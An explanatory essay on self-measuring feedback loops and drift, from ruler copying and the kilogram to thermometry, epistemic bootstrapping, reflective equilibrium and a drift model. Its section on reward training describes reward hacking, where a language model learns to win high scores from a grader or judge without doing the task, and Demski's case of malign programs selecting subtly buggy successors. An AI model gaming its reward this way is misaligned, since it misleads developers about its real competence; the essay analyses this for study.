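# Unchecked feedback loops: how a system that measures its own progress can drift unnoticed

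## What a feedback loop needs in order to correct itself

A feedback loop is a process whose results shape its next step. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. A school looks at its exam results and changes its lessons. An AI developer scores a model's answers and trains the model on the scores. Such loops can improve a system over many rounds, as long as the score rises when the thing people care about gets better. In an unchecked feedback loop, nothing outside the loop checks whether this is true, and the scores can climb while the real results stay the same or get worse.

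A workshop that makes metre rulers might start with one accurate ruler. A worker lays it on a strip of wood, marks the ends and saws. The workshop then sells the original and uses the copy as the pattern for the next ruler, and so on. The worker compares each new ruler with its pattern and sees no difference, but each cut is slightly too long or too short. Each ruler has its pattern's error plus its own, so the length the workshop calls a metre drifts even though every ruler passes inspection.

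The ruler in the worker's hand is the *yardstick*: the criterion by which a system decides that one output, action or version of itself is better than another. The true metre is the *target*, the thing that the yardstick ought to track; in other loops the target might be correct answers, patients' survival or pupils' learning. *Drift* is a growing gap between the two over repeated rounds. An *independent check* is a reading of the target whose errors the system neither produces nor influences, for instance a measurement with a metre bar from another town. The workshop has no such check. It is a *closed loop*, in which outputs, evaluations and corrections all come from the system itself. (Control engineers use the phrase differently: for them a thermostat is a closed loop too.)

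### Where an outside reading can enter

Most loops that improve something go through the same steps:

1. Propose. The system produces one or more candidates: a ruler, a lesson plan, an answer to a question.
2. Score. The yardstick gives each candidate a reading.
3. Keep. The system holds on to what scored well and drops or changes the rest.
4. Repeat. What the system kept becomes the starting point of the next round.

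The workshop adds a twist, because the ruler that the worker keeps is also the instrument that scores the next one.

How well an outside reading corrects a loop depends on where it enters. Suppose the owner buys an accurate ruler elsewhere and puts it among the candidates. The worker compares it with the house ruler, finds a mismatch and throws the good ruler away. Adding new candidates does little if the worker still uses the house ruler to choose which ones to keep. Scoring every new ruler against the outside bar works far better. Giving an inspector with the bar a veto over every hundredth ruler takes less work. The owner could also send a ruler away for testing once a year, which would reveal the error but correct nothing until somebody recut the pattern. A yardstick is *grounded* if independent checks can show it to be wrong and can also change it.

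Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that this division of labour has become unbalanced. AI models now propose code, proofs and experimental protocols so easily that the bottleneck is deciding which proposals to keep. Whether a modified system is better than its predecessor depends on the criterion used to compare them. If one family of models generates the proposals, sets the goal and judges the results, a rising score may reflect growing agreement among those models rather than greater competence.

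### Four faults of a yardstick

Complaints about bad measures run together several troubles that need different remedies.

A noisy measure gives readings that scatter around the true value, as when a worker's hand shakes and the same ruler measures a little long on Monday and a little short on Tuesday. Averaging more readings mostly fixes this. Noise does more harm when a loop selects the highest scorers, because the top scorer is probably lucky as well as good. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the simplest case as M = G + noise, where G is the goal, M is the measure, and the noise follows a bell curve. If G also follows a bell curve and chance accounts for half the variance in scores, a candidate that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better on the goal. That is still a gain, so plain noise exaggerates progress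 but doesn't reverse it.

When a measure is gamed, the measure itself stays the same, but the system finds ways to score well without meeting the target. Suppose a factory owner pays for every ruler that fits between two steel stops exactly a metre apart. The stops are accurate and never move, but workers soon learn that only the overall length earns money, and they stop taking care over the centimetre marks. Workers may find such a shortcut by deliberate cheating or by blind trial and error. Sometimes the measure itself stops working at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the gauges were designed for. The risk depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard a system searches for whatever scores well. A crude measure that works for years under light pressure may fail quickly under heavy pressure.

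When a measure changes along with the system it measures, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. In the workshop, each ruler is checked against the one it was copied from, so the hundredth appears exactly as long as the first, even if it is shorter. Averaging a hundred careful readings from a short ruler still gives the wrong length, and closing loopholes doesn't help because nobody has exploited one. The workshop needs a reference that stays fixed, or at least one that changes independently of its rulers.

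Finally, people may not agree on what the yardstick is meant to measure. Suppose the workshop awards a yearly prize for its finest ruler, and one judge takes "finest" to mean accuracy, another the grain of the wood and a third value for money. The winners may get stranger every year, but no metre bar could settle whether the judges have gone astray, because nobody can say what an independent check would measure. Much of what people ask of language models, such as a moving poem or wise advice, is close to this case. It makes sense to call a change drift only once people have agreed, at least roughly, what the yardstick was for. They can often agree on part of it. Even if they can't settle how good an essay's prose is, they can check whether its sources exist.

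A loop can have several of these problems at once. A grader that changes with the system it grades may also be noisy, and may have a weakness that the system learns to exploit.

### What Goodhart's and Campbell's laws cover

Goodhart's law, from the 1970s, comes up in almost every discussion of measures that go wrong. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had found what looked like a stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down, in Goodhart's view largely because banks, once free of the limits, began offering much better interest rates to compete for deposits. His law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote in its original form, holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse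 once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. By "target" she means the yardstick itself, the number that people have to hit.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." One of his cases was a school experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to items on the final test.

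Goodhart's and Campbell's laws both describe measures that people game. Campbell's law, unlike Goodhart's, also predicts damage to the thing being measured. For example, pupils who drill test items miss lessons they would otherwise have had. People judged by a number may also come to mistake it for the thing it measures, which accounting researchers call surrogation. Manheim and Garrabrant apply Goodhart's name to the effects of noise as well, and they place Campbell's law among the cases in which someone with their own goals manipulates the measure. They acknowledge that their categories do not match what the laws' originators discussed.

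Neither law fits the moving yardstick well. Both begin with pressure on an indicator, but in the ruler workshop nobody applies such pressure or stands to gain from a short metre. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, M is a single rule that turns any state of the world into a number, and the relation between M and G collapses. The workshop would need a new rule for every round (M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on). Their nearest example is a teacher who alters pupils' grades, but that teacher changes the readings and leaves the marking scheme alone. The laws also don't cover a yardstick without an agreed target, because both apply only to an indicator that once tracked something.

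A common defence against gaming is to use several indicators, so that a trick that distorts one will show up in another. This doesn't protect against drift when the indicators all come from the same source, because they can all share the same error.

### Why drift goes unnoticed

If a workshop makes each new ruler by copying the previous one and has no other way to measure length, it can't detect the error that builds up over many copies, because the ruler it would use to check has drifted too. Comparing each ruler with the one it was copied from doesn't reveal the drift, because the error in any single copy is small enough to pass.

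Until 2019 the kilogram was in a similar position. It was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. *Kilogram*, a short history from the American standards institute NIST, points out that the cylinder's mass was therefore always exactly one kilogram, even if it gained or lost material. Over a century most of its official copies grew heavier relative to it, by about 50 micrograms on average. NIST thinks it most likely that the copies gained mass and the cylinder lost some, but weighing them against each other could not show which had changed. Such comparisons would also miss a change common to all of them. When metrologists later washed the cylinder and six of the copies, they removed nearly the same mass of dirt from each. The kilogram is now defined by a constant of nature, which does not change with handling.

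A copy of the British imperial yard helped reveal that the standard itself was shrinking. NIST's history of American weights and measures describes the copy, a bronze bar called yard No. 11, which matched the standard in form and material. Comparisons in 1876 and 1888 showed changes that American officials could not reasonably attribute to No. 11 alone, so they began to suspect the standard. In 1893 they stopped following it and defined their yard by the international metre. The discovery depended on officials who were willing to doubt the bar that defined the unit. It also depended on a copy with a separate history, because the comparisons would have shown no change if both bars had shrunk by the same amount.

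When two instruments start to disagree, at least one of them has drifted, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Their agreement is evidence that both are accurate only to the extent that their errors are independent.

### Autonomy and isolation from correction

A feedback loop can correct itself without a human in it. Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy, where a system needs little human labour or schedules its own work, from the condition in which its training goals, evaluators and evidence all come from one family of models with no separate signal of correctness. A chess program that learns by playing against itself generates all its own games, but it can't change the rules or the definition of checkmate. A program that writes mathematical proofs can submit them to a proof checker, which rejects invalid steps regardless of how likely the program rated them to be correct. Software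 that rewrites other software can measure how fast the new version runs. Even when almost none of the material in these loops is made by humans, such checks can still expose errors.

Adding a committee to the loop provides very little correction if the committee sees only the system's own account of its results. Zenil and colleagues make a similar point about data: a large body of human text corrects little if it repeats what the model already contains. Their paper partly argues for their own preferred approach, in which systems build and test explicit models of how things work, but the distinction between autonomy and isolation does not depend on that approach.

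Self-correction is difficult when the evaluator also has to improve. In chess, checkmate is a fixed criterion, but a system that investigates an unfamiliar physical process may have to choose what to measure and which instruments to build. Each time it redesigns its tests, its standard for progress may shift. Outside checks also have limits. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the formal statement captures the question the mathematician had in mind.

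### How reward trains a language model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage of training, developers run the model on a huge collection of text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This teaches the model to continue text plausibly, but the only standard this stage provides for a better answer is closer resemblance to the collection.

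Training by reward is one such feedback loop. The model receives a question and writes several answers, with enough randomness that they differ. A grader gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high scorers more probable. In one common version, the algorithm compares each answer with the average of its group. If two answers out of eight earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25. The two high scorers are 0.75 above it and the rest are 0.25 below, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of their tokens in proportion. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Developers repeat this over many thousands of questions, often with a penalty that limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

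The algorithm receives only the number. A wrong answer that earns 1 pulls the weights as hard as a right one, and *reward hacking* is the result when a model learns to collect high scores without doing what the reward was there to encourage. A great deal therefore depends on where the number comes from:

- An answer key, or a program that runs tests on the model's code.
- A reward model. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then stand in for the people.
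- A *judge model*, which is a language model that reads answers and grades them. It may be a copy of the very model in training.
- The model's agreement with itself. The developer samples many answers to one question and counts the commonest as correct.

In *self-training*, a model learns from a signal that comes from its own outputs or judgements, with no reference answers. The standard it is measured against therefore changes whenever its weights do. A developer can prevent this by freezing an early copy of the model to act as judge, but the model can learn to get high scores from this fixed judge without improving.

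Judges also make mistakes, and their *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that they accept as right, can rise during training even if the judge itself doesn't change. Suppose a judge initially passes one wrong answer in a hundred, and those it passes tend to end with a confident closing line. Training makes such closing lines more common, so the judge ends up passing far more than one in a hundred of the model's wrong answers.

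To catch drift, developers need a *held-out check*, an independent test that they keep out of training and use only for auditing. For example, they could ask the model a set of questions with known answers every few hundred training steps. The check stays useful only while nothing in the loop responds to it. If developers train on those questions, or try fifty versions of the model and release whichever scores best on them, they are optimising for the check too, and it is no longer independent.

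## Philosophical arguments on whether a standard can check itself

An independent check may itself need checking. The owner of the ruler workshop could test the house ruler against a metre bar from another town, but that bar could also be inaccurate. The series of checks has to stop somewhere, so people always end up relying on a standard they haven't tested against another. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard can provide evidence of its own accuracy.

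### The standard metre and the private diary

In §50 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses the metal bar in Paris that then defined the metre. He remarks that it is the one object of which we can say neither that it is a metre long nor that it isn't. He was describing the bar's role in measurement, not attributing a strange property to it. People measured other things by comparing them with the bar, directly or through copies, but comparing the bar with itself would measure nothing. The bar lost this role in 1960, when metrologists redefined the metre by a wavelength of light. People could then measure the old bar like any other piece of metal.

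The American philosopher Saul Kripke thought Wittgenstein was wrong. In *Naming and Necessity*, from lectures he gave in 1970, he argues that people used the standard metre bar to pick out the length it had at a certain time, and that "metre" names that length whatever happens to the bar afterwards. If someone had heated the bar, it would have been longer than a metre. On Kripke's account, a standard can drift away from its own unit. If "a metre" just means the bar's present length, the bar is always a metre long, just as the old kilogram cylinder weighed a kilogram by definition. On either account, the bar provides no evidence about its own length.

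Wittgenstein's diary example, in §258, has no physical standard to check against. A man wants to record each occurrence of a certain sensation. He can't define it in words others would understand, so he concentrates on the feeling, writes "S" in his diary, and resolves to write "S" whenever it comes back. A week later he has a feeling and writes "S" again. To check whether it is the same feeling, he can consult only his impression that it is. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* quotes Wittgenstein's conclusion: "whatever is going to seem right to me is right." Wittgenstein adds that this only means we can't talk about "right" here.

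*Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* reconstructs the reasoning from the premise that a word has meaning only if some uses of it are correct and others incorrect, which is what distinguishes "table" from a squiggle. The diarist can't tell correct uses of "S" from incorrect ones, so "S" is not a word. The reconstruction also notes that, strictly speaking, the passage supports a weaker premise than the argument needs, because some of the diarist's entries may be wrong even if he can't tell which.

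Scholars still disagree about what Wittgenstein was trying to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* entry, Norman Malcolm's 1954 review of *Philosophical Investigations* became the standard version of the argument and the target of many supposed refutations, while later commentators have asked whether Wittgenstein meant to defend a controversial thesis at all. The question of drift requires only the weaker conclusion that if a writer's sole test of a record is the feeling that it is right, the writer can't detect any errors in it.

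In §265 Wittgenstein considers the reply that people do check one memory against another. A traveller who isn't sure when a train leaves, for example, may picture the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein answers that this helps only if the picture can itself be right or wrong about the real timetable. Otherwise the traveller is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. Comparing copies could reveal a smudge or misprint that affected only one of them, but it couldn't show whether the report is true, because every copy reproduces the same text.

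A. J. Ayer, a British philosopher, objected in 1954 that all checking ends in an act of recognition that is itself unchecked. Even a traveller who reads the printed timetable at the station has to recognise the figures on it. If every act of recognition needed a further test, nobody could finish testing anything. Ayer was right about this, but the printed timetable still has an advantage over the remembered one, even though the traveller may misread it. The railway printed it without regard to what he remembers, so it can contradict his memory.

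### The driver and her fuel gauge

Whether the diarist has anything to be wrong about is open to dispute. A fuel tank leaves no such doubt. Jonathan Vogel, an American philosopher, introduced the example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge works well, but she has no evidence that it does and has never looked into it. She reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see the needle.)
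2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full.
4. So the gauge was right this time.
5. She does the same every day for ten days, and concludes that the gauge was right every time.
6. So the gauge is reliable.

She has never checked the tank any other way, and she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

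Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism. In the version that *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses, a belief is justified if it comes from a highly reliable process and the believer has no reason to doubt it. The believer needn't know that the process is reliable. A reliabilist has trouble finding the mistake because each step seems sound. Steps 1 and 2 are acceptable because Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both in fact reliable. Steps 3 to 5 are simple logic, and step 6 is an ordinary generalisation from a run of successes.

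Stewart Cohen, who raised this problem in *Basic knowledge and the problem of easy knowledge* (2002), argued that it affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which people can learn from a source before they know that it is reliable. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* points out that requiring them to know this first would block the inference but bring back an old puzzle. If nobody can trust their senses until they have shown them to be reliable, it is hard to see how anyone could begin.

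Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, moves the example from gauges to eyesight. A man wonders whether his colour vision works, so a friend holds up coloured cards. The first looks red to him. He concludes that it is red, notes that its colour matches how it looks, and counts this as a success. Cohen objects that the man knows before he sees the first card that he will pass, so taking the test can't give him a reason to trust his eyes.

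Some arithmetic makes the objection more exact. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the gauge works) / P(pass if it is broken).

Suppose Roxanne begins with even odds that her gauge works. Under her method, working and broken gauges both pass every day, so even ten thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. Suppose she instead checks the gauge each day against a stick dipped into the tank, which could produce the same row of ticks in her notebook. A working gauge always matches the stick, while a broken one matches by luck one time in four. After one match, the probability that the gauge works is 80 per cent. After three, it is over 98 per cent, provided that the lucky matches are independent of each other.

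Cohen concedes that the card test provides some evidence. The colours might have seemed to flicker or change as the man looked at the cards, so he learns a little if they don't. Similarly, Roxanne might have noticed the needle jumping about while the car stood still. But if red things always looked green to the man, they would look steadily green. Passing such a test is therefore evidence only against faults that the test would have revealed.

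Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne's conclusion is unjustified, though some reliabilists accept her inference and argue that it isn't as bad as it looks. Philosophers disagree much more about which step to reject. Vogel proposed a ban on rule-circularity, which is the use of a belief-forming method to establish that the same method is reliable. He meant the ban to block the last step, the generalisation from a perfect record to reliability. Cohen asks why people who may not use a method to prove its reliability should be allowed to use it to prove its perfect record. He also imagines an oracle who tells the man with the cards that if his vision works a certain number of times in a row, it is reliable. The man can then deduce that his vision is reliable without generalising, but his reasoning is as absurd as before, which suggests that the problem arises at an earlier step.

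Jonathan Weisberg, another epistemologist, suggested a "no feedback" rule. When someone reasons from premises through intermediate conclusions to a final one, the intermediate conclusions can't be used to reach the final one unless the premises alone support it. Roxanne's premises are a list of gauge readings, which is no evidence that the readings are correct, so on Weisberg's rule nothing she derives from the list can be evidence of that either. The rule seems to identify the fault in her reasoning, but Cohen shows that it awkwardly lets the man with the cards believe that a card looks red and is red, while forbidding him to believe that its apparent colour matches its real one, which follows immediately.

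Weisberg also argued that the problem remains even for people who already know their source is reliable. In one example, Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's issue, believes it, counts it as a success for the paper, and becomes slightly more confident in the second sentence. She isn't entitled to that extra confidence. Cohen agrees, but thinks the explanation is simple. Before she opened the paper, she expected its first sentence to be true. By reading it she learned which sentence it was, and that has no bearing on whether the next one is true.

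Cohen's own solution is that people can have some reason to trust perception before they test it. Someone who supposes that a card looks red can reasonably conclude, under that supposition, that it is red. They therefore have some reason to believe, without looking at any card, that if a card looks red, it is red. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* examines whether this reasoning works. If it does, the man had some reason to trust his eyes before he looked at the cards, and looking at them added nothing to it.

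Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, blames the problem on too crude an idea of what "reliable" means. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object to Weisberg's sweeping rejection of such reasoning and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science about how researchers routinely use one part of a theory to test another. The best-known account of that practice, Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980), allows it only if the data could have counted against the hypothesis. Roxanne's notebook fails this condition because nothing she recorded in it could have shown the gauge to be wrong, whereas dipping a stick into the tank could have.

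### Thermometers without a true temperature

Scientists developed accurate thermometers without already having better ones to test them against. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, examines how they did it. The book makes a strong case that a standard can improve without an independent correct value to check it against.

Early thermometer makers marked the level of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water, and divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100, where their makers had set them, but disagreed in between. In one comparison reproduced in New York University lecture notes on Chang's book, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26 when a mercury thermometer read 50. When the mercury thermometer read 25, the water thermometer read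 5.

A thermometer marked in equal degrees gives the true temperature only if its liquid expands evenly as it warms. To find out which liquid does, one would have to plot each liquid's expansion against temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Measuring something unseen through something visible requires the law that connects them, but testing that law requires values of the unseen thing. One could avoid the problem by saying that each type of thermometer defines its own temperature, by agreeing to use one type, or by choosing whichever type makes the laws of heat simplest. Only someone who believes that temperature is a real property with one true value has to ask which thermometer is correct.

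Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher from Geneva, tested thermometer fluids by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees to produce a mixture at exactly 50, and a mercury thermometer gave the closest reading. But the calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any point on the scale, and checking that requires a thermometer. Pierre-Simon Laplace later favoured air over mercury, but his argument relied on a theory of heat that he couldn't test independently either.

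Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter working in the 1840s, found a test that needed much less theory. He took several thermometers of one type that differed only in something that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of glass in the tube. He heated them in the same bath and compared their readings. The bath has only one temperature at a time, so if the readings disagree, at least one thermometer is wrong, and nobody needs to know the true temperature to see it. Regnault called this requirement of agreement comparability. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes it as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity at all, and more than a preference for neatness.

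Regnault preferred air thermometers to mercury ones because air thermometers agreed more closely with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged as the bath got hotter, by several degrees at the top of the range, because the glass expands along with the mercury, and each kind of glass expands differently. His air thermometers, which measured the pressure of trapped air, gave similar readings even when he filled them with air of different densities.

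Regnault compared air thermometers with other air thermometers, so his test, like Roxanne's, was one of self-agreement. But he couldn't know the outcome in advance, and mercury thermometers, which many experimenters had favoured, did worse. In terms of Bayes' rule, the probability that a poor type of thermometer would pass was well below 1, so passing was some evidence that a type was good.

A type of thermometer might pass Regnault's test perfectly and still be wrong, if all thermometers of that type misread the temperature in the same way. According to the NYU notes, his comparisons went up to only about 340°C and didn't establish that air expands evenly. Chang accepts that there was no final proof. Regnault could always have varied something else, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to work with.

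Much higher temperatures were harder to measure. In the 1780s Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, silver appeared to melt at about 4,700 degrees, far above the modern figure of about 1,760. His critics estimated high temperatures in other ways, for example from the time a hot object took to cool or from the expansion of air. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, judged these standards "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and wrote that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

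The agreement between the cooling and air methods was still good evidence, because their errors had different sources. The cooling method depends on an assumption about how fast objects lose heat, and the air method on an assumption about how gases expand.

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from beliefs they accept without proof, use them to build something better, and then use the result to correct those beliefs. People first trusted the thermometer because it rose when things felt warmer, and later used it to correct their sense of touch. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermometer gives one reading. Regnault similarly used mercury thermometers in the work that established air thermometers, and Chang defends this.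 The copying in the ruler workshop allowed no such correction.

Temperature may be unusually easy to check. Heat expands metals, raises the pressure of gases, melts ice and burns skin, so one way of measuring temperature can reveal errors in another. Many other things people want to measure have far fewer effects to compare.

### Judgements about right and wrong

People also revise their standards of right and wrong, but they have no physical reference to check them against. The best-known account of how they can do this reasonably is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, described the idea as it applies to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that we justify particular inferences by general rules, and justify the rules by the inferences we are willing to accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we change whichever we are less willing to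 keep. Goodman acknowledged that this process is circular, but he thought the circle was a good one.

John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgements, which are those they make confidently and calmly, with no personal stake in the answer. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements. Where the two conflict, they revise the principles or the judgements until they fit. Some judgements, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, serve as "provisional fixed points", but even these are open to revision. People are less sure how a society should distribute wealth, so Rawls would have them rely more on the principles there.

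Unlike Roxanne's method, this one can show someone that they are wrong. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, and also that one should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, has to give up one of those beliefs. But the method may never reveal a mistake that fits everything else the person believes.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath make this point in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone who has considered the matter calmly, has nothing to gain, and is confident that people are morally required to occasionally kill at random. He adjusts his other judgements and principles until everything fits. He has followed the method correctly, yet his view is plainly unreasonable. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the value of the result depends on the quality of the initial judgements. If those judgements are required to be reasonable, then much of the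 justification comes from whatever makes them reasonable, and the mutual adjustment contributes less than its defenders claimed.

They also argued that Rawls's conditions can exclude good judgements. A person of colour has a stake in the belief that racial discrimination is wrong, so the condition against self-interest seems to rule it out as a starting point. T.R. Edward replies that such a person can begin elsewhere, for instance with the judgement that a university was wrong to fire a man over a tattoo that had nothing to do with his job. General principles that explain this judgement will also imply that discrimination by skin colour is wrong. The reply works as long as the person's judgements about tattoos are free of the bias the condition was meant to keep out.

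Defenders of reflective equilibrium have answered the random killer objection in several ways. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue that critics concentrate too much on the starting conditions and overlook the holistic and social side of the method. They would rather examine a distorted commitment during the process than try to filter it out beforehand. The killer would then have to face people who began from other judgements. How much this helps depends on how those people came by their views. If they all grew up with the same doctrine, their agreement adds no independent support for it.

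*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends a version of the method that puts outside limits on the starting judgements. A judgement that rests on a factual error doesn't count as considered, so evidence can rule some judgements out. For example, if a man would keep some children out of school because he believes they can't learn to read, a reading test could remove the basis for his judgement. But this limit wouldn't necessarily exclude the judgements of the random killer, who needn't be wrong about any fact.

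Other philosophers widen the method to include rival moral theories and knowledge from other fields. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, mentions a plausible suggestion that they did so partly to answer the charge that the method merely tidies up existing opinions. He doubts that appeals to reflective equilibrium can achieve what most philosophers expect. The American philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, expected less of the method. He regarded both intuitions and philosophical theories as opinions, and thought that bringing them into equilibrium was a reasonable goal. On this view, it is unsurprising that some people reach a consistent set of bad opinions.

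The defenders' best replies all add something to mutual adjustment, such as facts or people with a different history. These replies are persuasive to the extent that the additions could overturn a settled view, and Kelly and McGrath's objection still holds against adjustment alone. It is less clear what would count as a final correction, because philosophers don't agree that every moral question has one answer, whereas Regnault could assume that his bath had one temperature.

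### Learning when no feedback is final

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asks how a machine could learn what it should do if no source of instruction is completely trustworthy. His main example is language. Linguists haven't written down all the rules of English, texts contain mistakes, and native speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. Each of these sources is informative without defining correct English, yet nearly every child learns the language.

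Demski concludes that any single piece of feedback may be wrong, so a learner should be able to reinterpret it later. It might find, for instance, that a teacher's corrections are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". Demski also sees a problem with the loss function, the formula whose value a learning program tries to reduce and by which it measures its progress. If people write down what they value, the formula will contain errors, and a powerful optimiser will exploit them. They could have the machine learn their values instead, but then they need a formula for learning values well. If the machine learns that too, they need another formula one level up. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a new top level that nobody has checked.

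He would rather have no such level. He thinks people should be able to give "whole-process feedback", which can correct any part of the system that can adapt. His follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains why adding a supervisor doesn't achieve this. Suppose one set of hypotheses makes predictions, and a second set classifies which of the first are dangerous. Human feedback can train the second set, but those hypotheses may be dangerous too, and nothing in the design checks how they arrive at their classifications.

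Demski's first attempt at a solution uses quantilizers. A quantilizer takes a collection of options that people believe to be mostly safe, ranks them by score, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the option that scores highest. This limits the damage from a faulty score. If one option in a thousand is disastrous, the chance of picking a disaster is at most one in a hundred, even if every disaster lands in the top tenth. In Demski's recursive version, other quantilizers choose the scoring rule, the safe collection and the size of the top slice, further quantilizers choose the inputs to those, and so on. The aim is to reach a stable state in which another round changes nothing.

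Demski says that there would be many crazy stable states, so people have to steer the system by feedback. He finds two serious faults in this part of his design. First, once somebody has translated a piece of feedback into a change to the system, that translation stays fixed, however much the system later learns about what people mean. Second, the starting point is vulnerable, because malign programs in the first generation could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle bugs, and then disappear. Feedback against the original programs would achieve nothing, because the stable state would no longer contain them.

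A commenter on the follow-up suggested a simpler design in which the system keeps a log of its thoughts, and one component reads the log and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter saw a risk that it might remove its own ability to make further good modifications, but thought this could be overcome. Demski replied that the mathematics of such a system is unclear, since how much it trusts a hypothesis could depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis.

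Demski presents this as a research agenda with a proof of concept and reports no experiments. His proposal also faces Kelly and McGrath's problem. He says the system must start in a benign state, from which it can generalise human feedback sensibly, because a system that starts badly could interpret the feedback in a malign way. An open design allows correction at every level, but somebody still has to notice what is wrong.

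### When a self-check can fail

Roxanne and Regnault both compared a standard with itself, but only his check could have failed. The value of a successful self-check depends on how likely it was to succeed if the standard had been wrong. If success was certain either way, repeating the check adds no evidence.

Whether a standard can check itself depends on the kind of error. Regnault's test could expose a fault that varied with the glass, but not one common to all air thermometers. A search for contradictions can expose an inconsistent morality, but not a terrible one that is consistent. A claim that a standard passed its own test is therefore incomplete without an account of which errors would have made it fail.

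A check can also become impossible to fail. Suppose an instrument maker learns that customers want thermometers that agree, so he copies the degree marks on each new tube from the previous one, or destroys any thermometer that disagrees with the rest. His thermometers would pass Regnault's test, but their agreement would be evidence of how he made or selected them rather than of the temperature of the bath. Developers run the same risk when they train a model by rewarding it for agreeing with itself.

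## Mathematical models of drift and correction

A short equation with a few quantities can describe how fast an unchecked standard drifts and how much outside correction would hold it steady. Other models add features that the ruler workshop lacks, such as a choice among many candidates or a reward signal that may be false.

### The ruler workshop in numbers

Let b(t) be the error of the t-th ruler in millimetres, compared with the true metre. The error passes from one ruler to the next by this rule:

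b(t+1) = (1 − α) × b(t) + noise

The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the share of the existing error that an outside check removes each round. If α = 0, there is no check. If α = 0.1, the worker compares the pattern with the metre bar from another town before each cut and corrects a tenth of the difference.

In this invented example, the first ruler is exact and each later ruler is copied from the one before. Each cut adds a random error, as often too long as too short, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.1 mm. These errors partly cancel, so without a check the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of copies. It reaches 0.1 × √100 = 1 mm after 100 copies and 10 mm after 10,000, and keeps growing.

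With α = 0.1, each old error shrinks by a tenth per copy, so about half of it is gone after seven copies. The typical error levels off at 0.1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.23 mm, where the shrinking of old errors balances the new noise.

Now suppose the worker also cuts every ruler 0.02 mm too long. This bias is hard to notice beside the random error, but it never cancels. Without a check, it adds 2 mm after 100 copies, and it outweighs the random part from the 25th copy onwards. With a check of α = 0.1, it settles at 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 mm. It can't settle at zero because the check removes only a share of the existing error, so some error must remain for the check to offset the 0.02 mm added by each copy.

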